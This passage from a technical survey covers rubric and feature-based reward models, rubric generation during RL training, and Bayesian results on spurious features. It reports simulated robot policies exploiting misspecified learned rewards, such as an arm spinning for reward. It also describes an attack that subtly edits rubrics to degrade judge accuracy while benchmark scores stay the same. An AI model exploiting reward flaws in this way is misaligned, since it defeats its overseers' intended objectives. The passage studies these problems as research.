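To measure the effect of a single revision, which an average over a whole training run can't show, Tian and colleagues trained pairs of policies from the same checkpoint, with the same random state and data order. One continued with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The policy trained with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20. This is good evidence that a revision can cause an improvement, but it covers only three revisions, one for each type of video. The experiment also revised rubrics shared by all requests of a type, so it doesn't isolate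 the effect of request-by-request replacements. The shared-rubric version of the method gained only 1.1 points overall, less than the version with those replacements.

Replacing a saturated criterion is risky because, although it has no effect while every answer meets it, it would matter again if the policy stopped meeting it consistently. Tian and colleagues therefore generated new scripts and graded them on the criteria they had replaced. After the first of two passes through the data, 86.6% of scripts still got full marks on those criteria, and after the second, 90.4% did.

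The figure was 100% by definition when the criteria were replaced, so some decline would occur by chance alone. The study has no matching figure for a policy that kept its old criteria, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from forgetting.

### Training the generator and the policy against each other

In OnlineRubrics and RARE, an outside model writes the criteria and doesn't learn from the results. Ding and colleagues train the criteria writer, or generator, along with the policy. Both start from the same base model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the generator writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. A grader scores every answer on every rubric. The policy's reward for each answer is that answer's average score across the four rubrics.

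The generator's reward has four equal parts. The first three give it credit for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, for criteria that differ from one another, and for similarity to a rubric written by physicians. The fourth depends on how much an answer improves, as measured by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises it using the generated rubric. The first part pushes the generator to find weaknesses in the policy. The last two keep it from inventing criteria that separate the answers but are unrelated to good medical advice.

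Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the physicians' rubrics. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first two columns show the percentage of available points the model earned on medical questions, and the third shows how often it satisfied every constraint in a set of general instructions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
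| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Generated rubrics, with physicians' rubrics as a guide | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Generated rubrics, without a guide | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

With the guide, the method did best on all three tests. Without it, the policy improved on HealthBench, which supplied the training questions, but did much worse than the untrained model on the other two. Ding and colleagues present the HealthBench result as a sign that the interaction between generator and policy is a rich enough signal by itself. The other two results suggest that the generator's criteria suited the training questions but did not lead to better answers elsewhere. The researchers ran each experiment only once and warn that a generator and policy built from the same model may amplify each other's biases.

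With a frozen generator, which still wrote rubrics but no longer learned, the policy did better than with the physicians' fixed rubrics but worse than with the full method. So training the generator explains only part of the full method's gain over the fixed rubrics.

### Fixed criteria against new ones at every step

Gandhi and colleagues compared fixed and changing criteria while keeping the policy, the judge and the training settings the same. Their agent carried out tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. One task was to follow every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists. The reward used only the judge's verdicts, with no information about whether the agent had completed the task.

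A language model wrote the fixed list by proposing criteria based on 720 attempts by the untrained agent, then reducing them to 21 that covered all the tasks. In the changing version, the judge writes criteria for each task at every step. It starts from the instruction, adds criteria based on each of six attempts, and merges the results into about six criteria. The reward leaves out any criterion that no attempt failed.

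Gandhi and colleagues also tested "step credit". For each criterion, the judge identifies the steps that decided its verdict, and the update concentrates on those steps instead of treating every step in the attempt the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed criteria and step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
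| New criteria | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| New criteria and step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 |

On their own, new criteria raised the score by one point on the standard tasks and lowered it by 1.2 on the harder ones. Scores varied by one to two points between checkpoints of the same run, so neither difference means much. On a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete every task in a group of related ones, the score rose from 59.9 to 64.9 on standard tasks but fell from 42.4 to 40.6 on harder ones. The agent trained on a fixed list of criteria did surprisingly well, given that most of the 21 criteria had saturated by step 25.

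The clearest gain came from combining new criteria with step credit. Step credit can favour some steps over others only when an attempt passes some criteria and fails others. With the fixed list, it treated all steps alike in 76% of attempts, because the agent usually passed every criterion. The figure was 48% when new criteria were added.

The judge wrote 6,245 distinct criteria during training, and 84% of them applied to only one task. For the playlist task, one criterion was that the agent used only the user's own playlists. Just 18 criteria came up in ten or more tasks, and all of them covered themes already on the fixed list, such as protecting passwords and recovering from errors. So most of the new criteria were details of particular tasks rather than general values missing from the fixed list. Gandhi and colleagues did not have people check whether the criteria were valid.

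### Growth and replacement

All four of these methods limit the size of their working lists. OnlineRubrics adds a temporary set of criteria to a permanent one, RARE replaces criteria one for one, and EvoRubrics and DRACO write new lists at every step. The total number of criteria written keeps rising, but the grader uses only a few at a time.

Other methods from 2026 keep a lasting pool of criteria but limit it. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method despite the name, has a permanent base rubric and a pool of fixed capacity. It removes saturated criteria from the pool, then the oldest ones if it still needs room. In *SERPO* (2026), a new criterion can enter a full pool only if it is more useful than the weakest one there. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) puts new criteria on probation and retires those that nothing triggers for four rounds. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy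 and Rubric* (2026), rubrics stay at about five criteria but become more specific. For a problem about the area of a rectangle, a later rubric names the exact equation the answer should reach.

*Rubricon* (2026) is the exception. It adds criteria and then prunes fewer than it added, so after two rounds the rubrics are 19% to 82% larger than at the start.

These designs reflect different ideas about why new criteria help. According to Proposition 1, they add missing parts of what people want, which is a reason to keep them. The saturation argument is instead that they supply fresh tests, so there is reason to discard each one once the policy passes it.

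*MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria during training, and changed between 30% and 61% of them, depending on the dataset. The paper also trains a new policy from the start on the finished rubric. In two comparisons, this recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the original gains, which suggests that most of the gains did not come from a more complete description of a good answer.

That supports the view that criteria act as fresh tests whose value depends on when they arrive. Another possible explanation is that the finished rubric lacks some requirements the first policy learned early on, because MetaRubric rewrites criteria in place. The second policy would never have seen those requirements. Training a policy on every version of every criterion at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

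## Keeping the list short

Most methods that generate new criteria during training limit how many are in use at once. On the third view, every reward model needs such a limit, because each added feature has a downside even when there was good reason to add it.

One risk of a long feature list is that the model fits a coincidence. Suppose a traveller makes ten choices between pairs of trips, and the trips in each pair differ on a yes-or-no feature that the traveller doesn't care about, such as whether the booking code is an even number. The probability that this feature predicts all ten choices, in one direction or the other, is 2 in 1,024. With ten independent features like this, the chance that at least one predicts all ten choices is about 2%. With 1,000, it is about 86%.

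Each added feature is also another one the grader can get wrong. On 367 expert-written criteria, the language model that grades answers for *Rubricon* agreed with the experts' verdicts 72.5% of the time, and people without the relevant expertise agreed 64.0% of the time. *RubricEval* (2026) found that graders are less accurate when they check a whole list in one pass than when they check each criterion separately, which takes more calls to the grader. *RAR^2* (2026) has the grader judge each criterion several times to see which verdicts are reliable, and the benefit levels off at about five judgments. At that rate, grading eight answers takes 400 judgments with 10 criteria and 1,200 with 30. A longer list also gives people more to check.

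The case for a short feature list combines three claims that need separate evidence: using fewer features improves a reward model, choosing better features improves it, and designers should set a hard cap on the number of features.

### A controlled test with irrelevant features

Tien and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on irrelevant features, using three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, it brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

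The researchers wrote the true reward for each task. They trained an expert policy on it, added different amounts of noise to get runs of varying quality, and used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 of these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
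|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so poor optimisation didn't cause the behaviour.

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The network's input also included the angles and speeds of the joints, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. In the training runs, faster joints happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned to reward speed a little. These distractors caused the almost linear decline mentioned earlier, and removing them all drastically improved performance.

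### Why the test accuracy looked good

The test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs. Joint speeds in those runs stayed within a limited range, so a small reward for speed seldom changed which run scored higher. The policy then raised the speed far beyond anything in the data.

Suppose a reward model for trips correctly subtracts one point per €100 of price, but also adds 0.1 points for each photo in the trip's listing. If listings have at most five photos, the photos change a score by at most half a point, and the model still predicts most choices correctly. But an AI planner that writes its own listings could add 100 photos and gain ten points, enough to offset a €1,000 price increase.

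Higher validation accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

More data of the same kind might not have helped either. A chance match like the one with booking codes is very unlikely across 52,326 comparisons, so the link between speed and reward probably came from how the researchers generated the runs. If so, more runs generated the same way would repeat it.

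### When removing features is not enough

In Feeding, removing the distractors did not help because the network misused a relevant feature, the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. The robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training runs, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance. This distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

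Hiding a relevant feature did far more damage. In one version of Feeding, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

Reward learning performed poorly on the Itch Scratching task even with no distractors, more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and all the relevant information. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that indicated whether the robot had just made a successful scratch, which the network could in principle have learned from its other inputs but didn't.

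These experiments are strong evidence for removing features known to be irrelevant, but they don't show that a shorter list is better when nobody knows which features are irrelevant.

Later work has found similar problems in other settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates them to the video game CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the right because the coin was always on the right. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test where a language model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. If the other four were always fruit in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" worked perfectly there, but on other kinds of food the reward model often did no better than guessing.

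The remedies in these papers mostly add information instead of removing features. In the food test, the model learned the right rule when it was also trained on unlabelled questions from the new categories. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people to give a reason for each preference and trains the reward model to base its prediction on that reason. This significantly reduced the effect of distractors. For example, if a traveller says "I took the train because it was cheaper", the number of photos becomes a much less plausible explanation for the choice.

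### Criteria that made a judge worse

A bad list of written criteria can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. When it first wrote a rubric from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

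Their method for improving the rubric has five steps:

1. A language model writes criteria after seeing the question and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the language model splits it into more specific ones.
3. A misalignment filter discards any criterion that favours answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one.
4. A redundancy filter discards criteria that largely repeat others. Steps 2 to 4 continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
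5. The method sets the weights, reducing the influence of criteria that the same answers tend to meet.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench and on PPE, a collection of real people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
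| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from showing the language model sample answers. Splitting and filtering together added 3.2 points, and adjusting the weights added 3.3. Sample quality also mattered, since the full method scored only 62.3 when the samples came from GPT-4o itself rather than from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is lower than the score for unfiltered rubrics in the table. On PPE, splitting and filtering mattered more, because unfiltered rubrics did worse than no rubric even with sample answers.

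Even with filtering, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, because splitting criteria added more than the filters removed.

Shen and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain why longer lists can work. In the simplest case, all criteria are equally informative and have equal weights:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−m·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here m is the number of criteria, μ is how strongly each one favours the better answer, σ is the noise in its verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The list's length matters only through m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which can be read as the equivalent number of independent criteria. If ρ is 0.2, 10 criteria are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 20 to 4.2, and 100 to 4.8, and no list, however long, is equivalent to more than 5.

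Overlapping criteria add little, but in this model they do no harm as long as each one favours the better answer. A criterion that favours the worse answer can make the verdict less accurate. It therefore makes sense to check that each criterion favours the better answer before worrying about the length of the list.

The misalignment filter checks direction by assuming the stronger model's answers are better. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people value caution, brevity or honesty about uncertainty, and they recommend switching the filter off in those cases. Suppose a weak chatbot often admits it doesn't know a departure time, while a stronger one confidently guesses. The filter would discard a criterion that rewards the admission, although many travellers would want to keep it.

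### What happens when criteria are removed

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether some criteria were redundant. They took an existing dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria, removed one to three criteria at random from the training examples, and retrained the reward model. Its validation accuracy fell from 95.65% by at most 0.42 points.

This shows that many of the criteria were redundant for predicting those preferences. But held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem in Reacher. A criterion that rarely affects the comparisons in a dataset may still matter once a policy trains against the reward.

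Liu and colleagues' method compares the two answers in detail, quotes evidence for each difference, and then writes a few criteria. In one example, the longer of two summaries broke off mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric preferred it for its detail, but with the new rubric, which required a complete summary, the judge correctly chose the shorter one. Across three benchmarks, the judge averaged 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with criteria written in one step, and 85.8% with the new method. These results support selecting criteria carefully, but they don't isolate the effect of having fewer criteria.

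*Rubricon* argues for using no more criteria than necessary. It removes a criterion if the weak model's answers meet it more often than the strong model's, by more than ten percentage points. It also removes a criterion if a language model judges that a weak or evasive answer could meet it. For example, an answer could meet "discusses the price" by saying that prices vary.

To evaluate the results, *Rubricon* ranks answers from eight models with its own rubrics and with rubrics written by experts. Agreement between the rankings is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

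| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| One selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| After adding criteria | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| After pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| After a second round of both | 32.3 | 0.428 |
| Five drafts merged | 103.2 | 0.402 |

Adding criteria helped more than pruning did in the first round. The merged list of 103 criteria, repeats included, did better than a single draft, but a selection of 32 criteria did better than all 103. Using a language model to remove near-duplicates did not consistently help, because the model either discarded distinct criteria or left the duplicates in.

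*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied the number of criteria. Accuracy was 69.8% with one criterion, 70.2% with five and 74.4% with 20. The paper acknowledges that longer lists contain more noisy criteria, but argues that averaging dilutes their effect during training.

Uninformative criteria also dilute the useful ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some criteria predicted conversions well and others hardly at all, and including the uninformative ones made the total score a worse predictor.

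### Keeping overlap on purpose

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues against merging similar criteria. In its method, one language model plays five roles: a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model writes a short list of criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The method pools the lists and removes only exact duplicates. The paper argues that when several roles independently produce similar criteria, the overlap is a sign that those criteria matter.

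They also argue that a list written from one point of view has "dimensional blind spots". In one example, a user asked for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-role rubric rewarded listing all the companies. The five-role rubric rewarded pointing out that the request was impractical and proposing a narrower one, a criterion that shortening the single-role list could not have added.

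The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, as both rubric writer and judge.

| Rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One general evaluator | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| The same evaluator, five times | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Five roles, similar criteria merged | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| Five roles, similar criteria kept | 51.2 | 55.1 |

Repeating one evaluator five times helped much less than using five roles, so the gain didn't come from the number of criteria alone. Merging similar criteria lowered scores by at least five points with every model tested.

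It isn't clear why merging did so much harm. If three roles each give "states the total price" a weight of 3, price is worth 9 points before merging and perhaps only 3 afterwards. The merging step also removed criteria that conflicted with one another. Testing a version that merged criteria and added up their weights would show whether the wording or the weight caused the harm.

Fu and colleagues let overlap increase a concern's influence, while Shen and colleagues reduce it, and both report higher accuracy than their baselines. Overlap can mean that several people would care about something, or that one writer has repeated a point. When the same language model plays five roles, their agreement is only partly independent, because a bias in that model can appear in all five lists.

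### Lists that people can check

A short list is easier for people to read, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. *Rubricon* recommends that human experts always review generated rubrics. Experts could feasibly review a list of 20 criteria that applies to many questions, but hardly the 6,245 distinct criteria that the judge wrote in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues report that replacing generated rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 deliberately difficult comparisons. They also describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric cut accuracy on the targeted subject by up to 27.9% while benchmark scores stayed the same. Because a benchmark would miss such an edit, a person has to check the criteria directly.

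Automated checks can help with longer lists. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has simulated experts list the aims of a task and rate every criterion against each one, which exposes criteria that serve none of them. It also mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a related subject. If the real criteria don't score clearly higher than the decoys, the rubric has a problem. But the simulated experts are language models too, and may share the rubric writer's mistakes.

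The length of a list is also only a rough guide to how easy it is to check. "Is helpful" is a single criterion, but two reviewers could disagree about it on almost every answer. Replacing it with five specific criteria would make the list take longer to read, but reviewers would have less to disagree about.

### A hard cap

The evidence for a fixed maximum is weaker than the evidence for careful selection. In the experiments of *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, a cap of five criteria would have lowered the score by 4.2 points compared with a cap of 20. The right number also varies by task. In the datasets that *Rubricon* used, experts wrote an average of 7.4 criteria per everyday consumer question and 30.5 per professional task in finance, consulting and physics, although the professional set excluded tasks with fewer than ten criteria. A cap of 20 would rarely affect the consumer questions but would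 remove about a third of the professional criteria.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof applies equally to a list of a thousand criteria, though it is sometimes used as an argument against short lists. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, it is a better reason to revise a list than to lengthen it.

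A cap on the number of features forces designers to compare each new feature with those already on the list, which keeps out marginal ones. It can also keep out features that are rarely relevant but very important when they are. For example, wheelchair access might decide only one trip in a hundred. If features are ranked by average usefulness, it could lose its place to a criterion about tone, even though a traveller who uses a wheelchair can't take a trip without it.

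## Whether open-ended models invent features that are not there

A cap on the number of features would be easier to defend if models without one tended to add features that don't exist. Statisticians have studied the equivalent question for groups. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, which gives each group its own probability distribution, called a component. They fit it to data from a known number of groups and check whether the posterior settles on that number as the data grow. If it does, they call the model consistent.

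### One group that the model splits

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied a very easy case. Every point comes from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the right answer is one group. The model correctly assumes that each group is normal with a variance of 1, and it has to learn only the number of groups and their means. They proved that the posterior probability of one group still goes to 0 as the number of points grows.

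A longer paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), covers data from any finite number of groups and many kinds of component, including normal distributions and essentially all discrete ones. Its general result is weaker because it shows only that the posterior probability of the right number of groups doesn't converge to 1, not that it falls to 0.

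### Why small extra groups cost so little

Miller and Harrison trace the false groups found under a Dirichlet process mainly to the prior, which gives more weight to very uneven groups, rather than to the fact that the expected number of groups grows with the data.

The prior odds of putting one particular point in a group by itself, against keeping all n points together, are α/(n − 1). With α = 1 and 100 points, that is 1 to 99. But any of the 100 points could be the one by itself, so the total odds of splitting off a single point are 100 to 99, slightly better than even. With 10,000 points, the odds of each particular split are about 100 times lower, but there are 100 times as many possible splits. The total odds are αn/(n − 1), which stays close to α as n grows.

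Larger splits add to this. The total odds of splitting off some set of k points are about α/k when k is much smaller than n. With α = 1, the odds for k from 1 to 100 add up to 5.2.

These are only prior odds, and the data could still rule the splits out. The theorem therefore also requires that a split not reduce the likelihood by a factor that grows with n. The normal example meets this condition because moving one point into a new group changes only how well that point fits. A point at 0 is 0.71 times as probable in a new group as in the main one, because the new group's mean is unknown. A point at 2 is 1.9 times as probable in a new group, and a point at 3 is 6.7 times as probable.

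This factor averages exactly 1 over points from the true distribution. So for large n, the total odds of splitting off one point stay near α, their value under the prior. The average is also 1 for sets of two points, three points and so on. Adding the odds for all set sizes gives α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which has no upper limit, so the probability of a single group goes to 0.

### Good predictions from the wrong number of groups

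The extra groups usually do little harm to predictions. In Miller and Harrison's simulation with four real groups, a typical posterior sample had four large groups and two tiny ones. A mixture that assigns 0.1% of the points to an unnecessary group describes almost the same distribution as a mixture without that group. In many cases, Dirichlet process mixtures converge to the true distribution at nearly the best possible rate.

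Miller and Harrison therefore blame the way people use these models, not the models themselves. Biologists had used them to count separate populations of impala, sardines and other species, and officials may base conservation policy on such counts. The same issue arises when researchers treat a reward model's features as a list of what people value.

### Ways to recover the right number

Miller and Harrison held α fixed, but most users give it a prior. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can make the model consistent. If many points all belong to one group, a small α explains them best, so the estimate of α falls as points accumulate, which makes splits less probable. With a flat prior on α, for example, the estimate is about 0.2 for 100 points in one group and 0.1 for 10,000.

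That decline is slow, and whether it is fast enough depends on how the likelihood treats the larger splits. The main theorem of Ascolani and colleagues covers components with a limited range, such as uniform or truncated normal distributions, and requires the groups to be too far apart to overlap. With a fixed α, the model is inconsistent even in these easy cases. It is unclear whether the theorem extends to ordinary normal components with unknown variances and correlations, the most common choice in practice.

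Another solution is to put a prior directly on a finite number of groups. Suppose one group and two groups start with equal probability, and that if there are two, all proportions for dividing the points between them are equally likely. The prior odds of a split with one point by itself, relative to a single group, are then about 2/(n + 1), which is 2% for 100 points and 0.02% for 10,000. Tiny groups therefore become less probable as the data grow. Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior of such a model converges to the right number of groups, provided the components have the right shape.

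Setting a maximum number of groups is not enough to guarantee that a model finds the right number. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that several models with a fixed maximum above the true number are inconsistent too. They also extended an existing repair to more models. After sampling, an algorithm merges the small extra groups into others, which recovers the right number given enough data. But to choose the cutoff for merging, the user has to know how fast the model's estimates converge.

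To measure how much this matters in practice, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four normal groups, the smallest with only 1% of the points. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to find more than four groups, even with a prior on α. But researchers usually reduce the posterior samples to one representative grouping, and two ways of doing so gave four groups in all 50 datasets. This probably works because the extra groups are small and differ from one sample to the next. The choice of method matters, since another popular one produced 161 groups in one example.

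With the right components and a good summary, then, the invented groups are a minor problem.

### When the components have the wrong shape

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied mixtures with a prior on a finite number of groups, the type that Nobile had proved consistent, but did not assume that the components have the right shape. For example, each real group might be slightly lopsided while the model assumes normal distributions. Under mild conditions, the posterior probability of any particular number of groups then goes to 0 as the amount of data grows, so the model keeps adding groups however small the error in the shape.

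This happens because the posterior converges to the true distribution, and no finite number of normal components matches a lopsided distribution exactly. Suppose that using two components for one real group raises the log-probability of each point by 0.001 on average. After 1,000 points, the data are about 2.7 times more probable with two components than with one, which isn't enough to justify the extra parameters. After 10,000 points they are about 22,000 times more probable, and after 100,000 about 10^43 times. The penalty for extra parameters grows only as a power of the number of points, so the posterior eventually favors two components. Two components don't match the distribution exactly either, so with more data the posterior favors three, and so on.

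If the prior sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically settles on that maximum. Cai and colleagues note that the data then add nothing to the modeller's initial guess. One proposed remedy is the power posterior, which reduces the data's influence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) reports that this doesn't reliably give the right number either.

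The effect is large enough to show up in ordinary datasets. Chaumeny and colleagues refitted their four simulated groups with a restricted model that can't represent correlations between variables. The summary that had always given four groups usually gave seven, because one group had correlated variables and the model used four components to cover it.

They also analysed gene activity in 3,005 mouse brain cells, which biologists had classified into seven types. The table shows the most probable number of groups.

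| Model | With correlations | Without correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | 8 | 18 |
| Prior on a finite number of groups | 8 | 16 |

Leaving out the correlations added eight to ten groups, while the choice of prior changed the number by two at most. Summaries didn't remove the extra groups this time, because they were stable parts of the model's best description of the data rather than small accidents that varied between samples. The extra groups mostly subdivided those that the more flexible model had found, so the results were still fairly easy to interpret.

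### From groups to features

These theorems are about groups and don't apply directly to the IBP, but the counting argument carries over to the prior. Adding a feature that only one given trip has multiplies the probability of the table by about α/N, where N is the number of trips. There are N trips to choose from, so the total odds are again about α, which is also the expected number of features that only one trip has.

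The likelihood is harder to compare. If the number of trips grows but each trip appears in only a few choices, the data provide little evidence about a feature that belongs to one trip, and such features could persist as tiny groups do. If each trip appears in more and more choices, the data can show that the extra feature's weight is close to zero.

An unnecessary feature may also do more damage than an unnecessary group in a model that sorts points into groups. A group with 0.1% of the points has little effect on the overall distribution, but a feature that belongs to one trip can have a large weight, and a policy that maximizes reward would then choose that trip.

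The existing proofs for feature models concern items with many numerical measurements, such as patients with measured levels of many proteins. Chen, Gao and Zhao (2013) gave the first in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, showing that the posterior converges to the true number of features shared by each pair of items, given enough measurements per item. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to K⁴n³/p, for K features, n items and p measurements per item. Doubling the number of items therefore requires eight times as many measurements per item to keep the same bound.

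Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019) relaxed this requirement in *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* for cases where each feature belongs to a small share of the items. The number of measurements then has to grow only slightly faster than the number of items. In simulations with 50 items and ten true features, their sampler found an average of 13.6 features with 20 measurements per item, 10.7 with 50 and 10.3 with 100. The IBP therefore invented features when data were scarce, but most of them disappeared with more measurements per item.

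Both proofs are about the number of features that items *share*, which doesn't settle how many features there are. Consider two possible tables for three trips:

| | Three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | A, B | D, E |
| Trip 2 | A, C | D, F |
| Trip 3 | B, C | D, G |

In both tables, every trip has two features and every pair of trips shares one. In the model these proofs use, the distribution of the data depends only on those counts, so no amount of data can distinguish the tables, and their relative probability stays what it was under the prior. With α = 2, the IBP prior makes the four-feature table 5.3 times as probable as the three-feature one.

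Results on the number of features come from factor models, in which a few hidden factors explain the correlations among many variables. *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration* (2023) notes that the proven upper limit on the number of factors under the plain IBP is much larger than the true number. It also cites a 2022 proof by Ohn and Kim that the posterior converges to the true number under the two-parameter version.

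In a simulation by Ohn with four true factors, the two-parameter IBP overestimated the number of factors, and by more as the number of variables rose from 50 to 300. The convergent IBP stayed accurate. This need not contradict the proof, because Ohn kept the prior's settings and the sample size fixed as the number of variables grew.

The convergent IBP assumes a finite number of features and puts a prior on that number, much like the mixtures that Nobile proved consistent. *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (2024) develops a broader theory that covers other feature models of this kind.

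None of these results shows whether the plain IBP keeps too many features as items accumulate. A proof that it does would be the counterpart of Miller and Harrison's theorem. The convergence proofs also assume the noise has the right form, and they don't cover features inferred from choices.

### Human error that looks like value

In reward learning, the assumed rule for how people choose plays the same role as the assumed shape of a component in a mixture model. The Bradley-Terry formula and its extension to demonstrations are simple rules that people don't follow exactly. If Cai and colleagues' argument carries over, a model that can add features will use them to fit the differences between the rule and what people do. Their theorem is about mixtures and doesn't prove this, but a small example shows how it could happen.

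Suppose a traveller follows the Bradley-Terry formula except on 2% of choices, when they aren't paying attention and choose at random. One trip is five points worse than its usual alternative. The formula predicts that the traveller will pick it 0.7% of the time, but the random choices raise the actual rate to 1.7%. The model can raise its prediction to match by giving the bad trip a feature of its own, worth 0.9 points. Shrinking all its weights instead would make its predictions worse for closer choices.

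With 100 trips and α = 2, the IBP's prior odds against that feature are 50 to 1. After 100 choices between the two trips, the feature typically makes the data only 1.7 times more probable. After 1,000 choices it makes them about 180 times more probable, and after 10,000 about 10^22 times. Having to learn the feature's weight adds a penalty, but the penalty grows much more slowly. With enough data, the model would therefore conclude that the traveller sees something good in the trip, when they were only careless.

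Görür and colleagues assume that 1% of choices are coin flips. This would prevent this error if the rate were right, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose a booking site lists flights first, and the traveller often takes the first result when tired. A model that has no data on the list's order would give flying a positive weight. It would predict the traveller's bookings on that site quite well, and more data from the site would make it more confident. But an AI planner using the same reward would book flights that the traveller wouldn't want when rested.

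The remedies for tiny extra groups would do little to remove the flying feature. It would appear in nearly every posterior sample, so a summary of the samples would include it. It would explain many choices, so it would rank high on a capped list.

Models that sort people into types face a similar problem, and the theorem is more relevant to them because they are mixtures. Such a model could treat one traveller who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night as two people with different values. Mismatches of this kind may have contributed to the 30 to 50 features for nine celebrities and to the irrelevant colour in Choi and Kim's learned reward, but neither study tested for them.

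For the mouse cells, letting the model represent correlations removed far more groups than changing the prior did. If reward models behave the same way, a better model of how people make mistakes would remove more spurious features than a better prior on the number of features.

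## Whether choices can reveal which features are real

A reward model with the correct rule for how a traveller makes mistakes, and unlimited choices to learn from, could predict what the traveller will choose, at least among trips they have already compared. Görür and colleagues sought only this kind of prediction. Learning the reward behind the choices is harder, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. Learning the features is harder still, because different features can add up to the same reward.

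### Many lists of features for one reward

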